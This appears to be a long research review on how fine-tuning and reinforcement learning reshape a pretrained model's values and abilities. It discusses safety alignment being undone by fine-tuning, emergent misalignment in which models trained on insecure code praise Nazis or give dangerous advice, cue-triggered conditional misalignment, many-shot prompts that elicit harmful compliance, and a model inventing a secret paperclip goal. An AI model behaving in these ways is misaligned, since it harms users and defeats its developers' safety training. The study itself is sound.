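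Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so a lower loss might only mean that an earlier checkpoint writes more predictable responses, not that the model is being drawn back. Subtracting each checkpoint's average loss on its own responses would remove this problem. Another limitation is that every checkpoint in the comparison had already been through some SFT, so none of the targets was the pretrained model's own output.

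The rebound test measures behaviour directly. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples performed better before the unsafe or negative training, but then deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off.

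Training on unsafe answers would make almost any model less safe, so the decline alone isn't evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The models that started out best aligned ended up least safe, which is a more distinctive result. A pull towards the pretrained state would explain why the models converged, but not why the best-aligned ones fell below the others. Perhaps training on one kind of answer also makes a model quicker to learn the opposite kind, since the two datasets share their prompts and format.

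The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues interpret both trends as stronger elasticity. But larger models often learn faster from the same number of examples, which would also produce a steeper drop. The TinyLlama comparison avoids this problem because the versions are the same size, but it covers only a narrow range of pretraining.

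### Whether models really move back towards the base model

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the aligned one to check which direction fine-tuning moved the model. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples. With randomly chosen examples, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers still rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

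After this training, the Qwen model was closer to the pretrained model (0.15) than to the aligned one (0.23). The Llama model remained much closer to the aligned model (0.11) than to the pretrained one (0.55). A model can therefore lose much of its safety without returning most of the way to its pretrained distribution.

Bach and colleagues also compared examples that produced large gradients, which tend to change the weights more, with examples whose gradients were near the median. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe. For Qwen, the attack success rate was 18.4% with large-gradient examples and 5.8% with near-median ones.

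This fits elasticity, but the evidence is correlational. The examples with large gradients were also mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style. Some of the movement towards the pretrained model may therefore be a return to short answers rather than to old values, and a single divergence figure combines the two.

### The imprint of earlier training

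Huang and colleagues question whether a model that has gone back to its old behaviour has also returned to its original state. They first trained base models on a behaviour, such as answering safely, then on the opposite behaviour until each model's score was as close as possible to its original level. Finally, they repeated the first kind of training.

Models that had spent longer in the first stage learned faster in the third, even though their scores had been matched beforehand. This held for safety, positive and negative sentiment, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Each experiment used three random seeds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the first stage leaves an imprint that doesn't show up in the score. A model whose misalignment has been trained away may therefore be easy to misalign again.

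In their theory, the imprint remains in the model's conditional distributions, meaning which tokens it favours when its response will turn out to be aligned and which when it won't. Suppose a model answers safely 30% of the time both before the first stage and after the second. Its safe answers might originally have begun in dozens of ways, but now nearly all begin with the same phrase from the training data. To make safe answers more common, further training now only has to make that phrase more likely. If the theory is right, the model's output probabilities haven't fully reverted, and measuring its divergence from the original model could reveal the difference.

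The same theory divides each SFT update into two parts. The driving force depends on whether the new data resemble the model's aligned or non-aligned responses. The rebound force depends only on the model's current distribution. In a simplified version where training on one token doesn't affect others, the rebound force is

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the token probabilities in aligned and non-aligned responses. The sums are larger when probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. If p is 90%, the aligned responses all start with the same token and the others are spread evenly over ten, the force is −0.89. If the aligned responses are also spread over ten tokens, it is only −0.08.

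The theory predicts that alignment on narrow data is easier to undo. Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets were less safe after the first stage and lost safety faster in the second, including when the second stage used Alpaca data unrelated to safety. The researchers note that they can't measure the forces themselves in a large model, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it.

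Despite its name, the rebound force doesn't refer to pretraining. If new training data matched the model's current distribution exactly, the driving and rebound forces would cancel. A model that seems to spring back to its pretrained behaviour may be showing the ordinary effect of training on data that no longer contain the aligned behaviour. The experiments on emergent misalignment fit this view, because a few steps of benign training undid misaligned behaviour about as readily as unsafe training undid safe behaviour.

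### Why values can move quickly and still be easy to reverse

The finding that SFT sets a model's values seems compatible with the elasticity finding that post-training fails to preserve them, because most reversal experiments also use SFT, with data chosen to teach the opposite behaviour. A few hundred examples can undo earlier training, which is further evidence that SFT strongly affects whatever its examples address. By itself, this is only weak evidence about how much of the pretrained model remains.

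Experiments that continue training on unrelated data are more informative, because the new data don't direct the model toward or away from aligned behaviour. Safety declined in those experiments too, so a model can lose aligned behaviour without being trained against it. But the Llama model remained far from its pretrained version, and even deliberate reversal didn't erase the imprint of the first stage. Both results count against a general return to the base model.

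A KL penalty bounds a model's deviation only while a developer is training with it, and a later user who fine-tunes the model without one can move it in any direction. To find out whether pretraining determines that direction, researchers could apply the same alignment training to models with different pretraining, fine-tune them all on the same unrelated data, and measure whether each one moves towards its own base model.

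## Tests of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

It is hard to test whether an assistant's values were already present in its base model, partly because nobody can mark an opinion right or wrong. Abilities are easier to study because a program can check many kinds of answers. If an ability is treated as a disposition to answer correctly, researchers can sample the base model many times and see whether it ever gives the correct answers that the trained model gives reliably.

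### How a model can improve and still solve fewer problems

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a benchmark. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. With a large k, the score depends mostly on whether the model can solve each problem at all. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but its pass@256 is 92%.

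Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves half the problems in a benchmark 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 21% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the success rate on the easier half to 80% and lowers it on the harder half to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 61%. The trained model does better with up to four attempts per problem, and the base model does better with five or more.

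Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in nearly everything they tested. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k increased, in mathematics usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

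On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, about as high as to the more typical of its own answers, although this check used only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already sample, an effect that Matrenok and colleagues call sharpening. Six algorithms gave similar results, and on held-out problems each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

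Sharpening fits the reweighting claim, but a fall in pass@256 doesn't follow from it. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and others get 0, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of success on every training problem by exp(1/β), so the exact optimum has a higher pass@k at every k. Yet in one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The fall must have come from the training process. That run used eight samples per problem, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields no correct sample in 92% of groups, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights used for all of them.

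Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 similar to that of a run without the penalty and made pass@128 much lower. A penalty that small barely constrains the model, so this result is weak evidence about stronger penalties. Drawing 32 samples per problem instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, and making the trained model's output more random also recovered only part of the drop in pass@k.

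### Lucky guesses and the limits of sampling

A large k also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, with a seventh unclear. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

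Guessing therefore doesn't account for the result. It is harder to decide what counts as an ability the base model "already had". If the base model produces a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts, training it to produce that solution most of the time requires only about six nats of divergence, well within what training can do. Pass@k can show that the base model had an ability but not that it lacked one, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1%, or one in a billion.

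### Combining known skills

The main argument against the sharpening view is that training can join familiar skills into something the base model practically never does. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of text. Their model could already predict the output of each function separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, it could handle pairs it hadn't seen and chains of more than two. The skill transferred to a different task for which the model knew only the individual steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

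*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closer to answering Yue and colleagues directly, because the researchers knew the whole pretraining distribution. They pretrained a network on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this reinforcement learning, the network solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the network on its own correct answers helped only early on.

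This is consistent with the reweighting claim. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of about 0.3%. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the success rate becomes 59%. That takes about 8.8 nats of divergence over the five steps, and no output that had zero probability becomes possible. For anyone using the model, though, the ability is new. The theorem also doesn't cover how success on short problems carries over to long ones.

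In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They mastered calculations that split evenly into two parts before long, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the latter.

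Other experiments found much less evidence of new abilities. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems worked well if the model had seen two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the sub-problems on their own. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

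A likely explanation is that training can reinforce combining skills only if the model sometimes succeeds at it. *OMEGA*'s training problems never rewarded a combination. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had never chained two steps may almost never have completed three. Two-part problems are easier to start with. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this at a larger scale, with models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. It joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. On three-part problems, the smallest model's average accuracy was 69% after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

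### Telling elicitation from teaching

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that it is very poorly understood whether fine-tuning in general brings out abilities a model already has or teaches it new ones, and they cite findings on both sides. Donoway and colleagues reported in 2025 that small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. But Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models reasoned poorly in ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, even when they could translate them, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because the models in the cipher study did improve. Neither study used the kind of reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues examined.

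Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They point out that an ability a model has but doesn't show can look exactly like one it lacks, if one compares only scores before training. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer before learning from it than the finished model predicts new ones:

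EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

Two models with identical scores before training and identical scores after it can have different excess description lengths (EDL). Suppose both start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, which gives a loss of one bit per question, and end up almost always right. If one gets there after a single example, its EDL is about 1 bit. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 500 bits.

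*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Sometimes one example is enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

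How much reasoning can be elicited from a model depends on its size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every k, and concluded that imitating a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, adds new reasoning patterns. In a larger model, some of the same gain might come from eliciting abilities the base model already had.

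### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran every stage of training in chess, where an engine or a known solution can check each move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles with every move right. Four model sizes went through reinforcement learning, from 36 combinations of size and amount of pretraining.

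The average results resemble those of Yue and colleagues. Pass@1 kept rising with reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same computation for more pretraining could raise pass@16 more. These averages combine different effects on easy and hard puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made almost absent correct moves common, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@16 can therefore stay unchanged when gains on some hard puzzles offset losses on others.

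Pretraining still strongly influenced the outcome. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. As total computation grew, however, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter chess model.

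Sharpening and discovery both occurred in the same run, so treating them as strict alternatives seems mistaken. These experiments were smaller in scale than leading developers' training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let models overtake their base models at large k, and the long ProRL runs suggest that it can on some problems.

### Training for coverage

If sharpening is partly a result of the objective, a different objective should reduce it. Matrenok and colleagues derived the exact optimum when the reward is pass@k itself. Raising the success rate p slightly adds k(1 − p)^(k−1) to pass@k for each unit of p, which is large when p is small and almost zero when the model nearly always succeeds. At the optimum, this marginal gain equals the marginal cost of divergence:

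k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β ln { [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] }

Here p_ref and p* are the success rates of the reference model and the optimal model. The left side is also the factor by which pass@k training effectively scales the reward on that problem, which gives the prompt-dependent β described earlier. The next table gives the equation's solutions for two problems, with β = 0.5.

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
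|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 1% | 26% | 57% |
| Optimum for pass@1 | 88% | 7% | 48% | 84% |
| Optimum for pass@4 | 61% | 24% | 43% | 99% |

Training for pass@4 gives up some reliability on the easier problem and more than triples the success rate on the harder one.

This does not require drawing k answers at a time. A developer can estimate p_ref once, from samples of the reference model, and then adjust the reward or β for each problem in an ordinary algorithm. Matrenok and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after SFT and on the Qwen3 4B base model. They trained on the MATH dataset and tested on the 2026 AIME, which was held after both models were released. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for k above 1 usually produced a smaller pass@1 gain than ordinary training but a larger gain when the model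 had more attempts.

On difficult programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the starting Qwen3 model eventually caught up with the version trained for k = 1, but versions trained for larger k kept more of their lead. On the hardest MATH problems, the method drew only one new answer per problem and matched an algorithm designed for pass@k that needs at least k.

The researchers say that gains at large k "point toward acquisition of novel behavior", but acknowledge that these scores don't prove it. Their theorem suggests a more modest reading, because the optimum is still a reweighting of the reference model's outputs.

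Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), change the penalty instead. They argue that the usual reverse KL penalty speeds up the loss of coverage and that removing the penalty does nothing to prevent it. Their method uses forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, and estimates the penalty from samples of the starting model. In tests on mathematics and database queries, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented the loss of skills outside the training tasks.

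The direction of the KL penalty matters for rare methods. Suppose the starting model uses a correct method in 2% of its answers. Dropping that method completely adds only 0.02 nats to a reverse KL penalty, but a forward KL penalty grows without limit as the method's probability approaches zero. Forward KL therefore protects rare methods from disappearing, though it doesn't make equally good methods equally common.

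### From abilities to values

A correct answer can be recognised as soon as a model samples it, however rare it is, but a value can be reinforced only if raters can recognise it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a reference model's responses expresses a value that developers want, and β is 0.1. If a perfect checker gave these responses a reward of 1 and all others 0, the value would appear in 96% of responses at the optimum. If raters instead noticed the value 60% of the time and wrongly credited other responses 5% of the time, the average rewards would be 0.6 and 0.05, and the share at the optimum would be only 20%. If raters couldn't tell the difference at all, the share would stay at one in 1,000.

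Actual training would probably do worse than the optimum. Only about one in 84 of the credited responses would really express the value, so early in training the model would learn mostly from responses that don't. The evidence that reinforcement learning depends on what a model samples therefore applies to values at least as strongly as to abilities.

The evidence on coverage applies less well to values. One correct proof in 256 attempts shows that a model can find the proof, but one honest answer in 256 doesn't make a model honest. When the question is about values, sampling many responses mainly reveals failures. A model that behaves well 99% of the time has a 92% chance of behaving badly at least once in 256 responses. Yue and colleagues treat the loss of rare responses as a drawback, but a developer wants to lose those responses when they are harmful. Pass@k would also be a poor objective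 for teaching values, because it gives the least weight to prompts where the model already behaves well 90% of the time, and a developer may most need 99.9% on those prompts.

The work on combining skills supports the narrower conclusion that a model can learn a rare combination of familiar parts and extend it to new cases, provided that training rewards the combination when it occurs. A value might likewise combine dispositions that the base model already has, such as candour and tact. But all of these experiments used an exact check of the final result, and none tested whether a less reliable rater would be enough. Demonstrations avoid part of the difficulty because a developer can write responses that express the value instead of waiting for the model to produce them.

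## Evidence from personas: generalisation, behaviour and internal representations

Demonstrations can also change behaviour that they never show. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise Nazis when asked about an unrelated subject. The exponential tilt can't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. One explanation is that a base model has learned to imitate many characters, and that training it to act like a certain kind of character in one situation makes it act like that character in others.

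### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out this explanation in February 2026 and called it the persona selection model. To predict text well, a network has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to simulate them. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which a woman asks a former coworker for a reference. He secretly wants the same job, and the model has him write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas, and argue that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes.

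In Marks and colleagues' more formal version, pretraining produces a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, others rude or manipulative. Each post-training example gives more weight to the Assistants that would have responded that way and less to the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the prompt narrows further. They use this to explain why a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make a model comply with one it would normally refuse. They also allow for post-training to teach abilities that no character in the pretraining text has, such as using Anthropic's format for operating software tools.

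Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both described language models as simulators of agents or characters in 2022. The later work they credit includes *Conditioning Predictive Models* and writing by Shanahan, Byrnes and nostalgebraist.

On a stricter view, fine-tuning is conditioning, so the finished model is still purely a predictor of text and the fine-tuning data is evidence about who is writing. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian result is similar, but the update is to the probabilities of responses to a prompt and requires no assumption about characters.

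Marks and colleagues think this view is too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that asked for help with a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave heads and tails nearly equal probability. Pure prediction gives no obvious reason to favour the outcome the Assistant would like, so post-training seems to have changed more than the model's representation of the Assistant.

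### How traits that nobody trained can change

The persona account can be written as a mixture, much like the one Wolf and colleagues used. If w_c is the weight on character c, the model's probability of giving response y to prompt x is

P(y|x) = Σ w_c P(y|x, c)

and, if fine-tuning were exactly conditioning, training on examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on would change the weights to

new w_c ∝ w_c × P(y₁|x₁, c) × P(y₂|x₂, c) × …

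Suppose a base model has only three possible Assistants, and every training example is code with a vulnerability the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of adding a vulnerability | Chance of a harmful answer to an unrelated question | Weight after one example | Weight after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 80% | 1% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.01% |
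| Careless | 19% | 20% | 0.1% | 70% | 23% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 20% | 15% | 77% |

The overall chance of a harmful answer to the unrelated question rises from 0.3% to 3% after one example and 15% after three, although none of the examples involved that question. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to supply it, the weights wouldn't change and the chance would stay at 0.3%.

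Under the exponential tilt, an unrewarded trait such as British spelling can change along with rewarded ones, but only within a single prompt. Under the persona selection model, such changes can also extend to other prompts, and the link between traits comes from the pretraining text.

A fine-tuned model then inherits correlations between traits from its base model, as well as how often each trait occurs. Two base models could give each kind of answer at matching rates and still react differently to the same fine-tuning, if one associated bad code with malice and the other with carelessness. This might also help explain how fine-tuning brought out biases that Itzhak and colleagues barely saw in the base models.

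### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for linked traits is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security vulnerabilities that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the models unrelated questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

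Most answers remain harmless, at least in some models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code and had another model rate its answers to 24 questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The average stayed above 90 on 19 of them. The largest drop, from almost 100 to 74, came when the question about a quick buck was placed inside a code template. If fine-tuning were exact conditioning, thousands of examples should have left almost all the weight on the character that best fitted them. Either that character is only occasionally harmful outside programming, or the update is much weaker than Bayes' rule implies.

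The effect isn't specific to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and also tested datasets of incorrect advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All of them produced more misalignment than insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The persona selection model can explain this, since someone who gives an absurd answer might be joking. But it could also have explained the opposite result, since subtle errors can look like honest mistakes.

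Marks and colleagues also cite generalisation unrelated to harm. A model trained to use archaic bird names started answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. Another, trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film, behaved like the evil one when told the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set. In a third experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing this.

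### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on insecure code causes misalignment because the code suggests a bad character, changing what the code suggests should remove the effect. Inoculation prompting does this by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on Betley and colleagues' data. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned if the training prompts ask for it. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

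*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment often remains but appears only with a cue. In one of Betley and colleagues' original control experiments, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting models seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

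Mixing in good data hid the misalignment in a similar way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip.

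These results are consistent with a model that draws its Assistant from a distribution of characters that depends on context. No consistently good or bad character would produce both the harmful and the harmless training examples, so a model that fits them all has to switch between characters. The misbehaviour was also more extreme than anything in the training data, as the persona account would predict.

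The cues that trigger misalignment are harder to explain in terms of character. After inoculation, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. An instruction to behave well is poor evidence that the Assistant is malicious, so the model seems to have associated bad behaviour at least partly with the prompt's form, regardless of what the prompt implied about the Assistant. Inoculation still reduced misalignment, and it left less conditional misalignment when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning.

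### Human bodies and paperclips

As a second kind of evidence, Marks and colleagues point out that deployed assistants sometimes behave like characters from the pretraining text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

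In another case, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it by writing that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have rewarded this goal.

The paperclip example is better evidence that such details come from pretraining than the phrase "our bodies", which could come from the many SFT demonstrations written by people. But the opening sentence in the paperclip example already presupposed a secret goal, so the example shows where the model found a plausible goal and gives no reason to think that Claude had that goal beforehand.

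Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying network, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and behaviour that isn't human-like can be explained as poor simulation.

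### Representations that survive post-training

The third kind of evidence comes from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept such as sarcasm. They can also test whether a feature affects the output by strengthening or weakening it while the model writes, which they call steering.

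Marks and colleagues report that tools for finding features in a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. The same features tend to represent a trait whether it belongs to the Assistant or to another character. In emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or suppress misaligned behaviour. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

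*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such a direction for a trait, taken from early in pretraining, could still steer the fully post-trained model. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed a trait, and most of the suppression of traits happened during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that emotions in text could be read from a base model's activations as accurately as from those of an instruction-tuned version.

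The Assistant's place among the characters may also predate post-training. In Anthropic's *assistant axis* research, the largest difference between personas in three models was how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

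These findings show that post-training reuses much of what the network has learned, but not that the network keeps the same values. Training could move the Assistant from one end of an honesty direction to the other without changing the direction itself. Marks and colleagues note that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods may make reuse look more common than it is. Some features appear only after post-training, including ones for refusals, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

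### Predicting misalignment from the earlier model

If narrow fine-tuning draws on what a model has already learned, the model's earlier state should help predict which questions it will later answer badly. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice. They recorded the activations that each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. They then fitted a regression to predict from these activations how harmless the answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning.

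On questions the regression hadn't seen, the pretrained model's activations explained 27% to 48% of the variation in harmlessness, depending on the data. The instruction-tuned model's activations explained 22% to 52%. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the activations no longer predicted them.

On the larger question sets, the pretrained and misaligned models' harmlessness scores had a correlation of only about 0.3, so one set of scores accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The misaligned model's scores also did not simply return to their pretrained level. On a question about gender roles, the pretrained model scored 78, the instruction-tuned model 100 and the model trained on insecure code 99. On the quick-buck question inside a code template, the corresponding scores were 96, 100 and 74.

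The activations may predict well only because they encode the subject of the question. Almost any model without safeguards will give more harmful answers about explosives than about gardening. A regression on activations from an unrelated model would help separate this effect from anything specific to the starting model. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar control for their comparison of scores, using a pretrained model from another family.

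Another of their results is hard to explain with the persona account. They fine-tuned models on either the lowest-voted or the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Someone who writes popular chemistry answers is presumably knowledgeable and helpful, so the misalignment from the highest-voted answers looks more like the loss of earlier safety training that Bach and colleagues saw after harmless fine-tuning.

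Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that ordinary generalisation explains emergent misalignment better than a change of persona. Using the instruction-tuned model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned model's responses tended to be more evil for closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil scores across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used each network's best-performing layer, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation.

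Distance made no difference when a model was instead told in its prompt to be evil. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%, although the content stayed the same.

This is good evidence against the idea that narrow fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, under which the Assistant can vary with context. But the persona selection model doesn't specify how much the Assistant varies or which contexts matter, whereas Li and colleagues' distance measure gives a prediction about this.

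### Could the evidence have been read either way?

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post argued that their theory would have explained the opposite results just as well. If training on insecure code hadn't caused broader misalignment, they could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. The commenter wanted them to make surprising predictions in advance.

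One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary accidents, because the few lines of code the assistant fills in always contain a vulnerability. The author wouldn't have taken a lack of misalignment as strong evidence against the theory, but thought it would be absurd to count it as support. The bird names are a clearer case, since they are surely more typical of 19th-century writers than of modern ones. The author added that emergent misalignment had persuaded many people, including the author, to take personas more seriously, so nobody had gone looking for it to support an existing belief.

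The commenter still thought that careless programmers so outnumber malicious ones that bad code should suggest carelessness. In the three-character example, that is true after one vulnerability but not after three. With thousands of examples, the initial numbers hardly matter, and the result depends on which character would add a vulnerability most consistently. Researchers could use this explanation to predict the result before any fine-tuning, by comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to the training examples after a description of a careless programmer and after a description of a malicious one.

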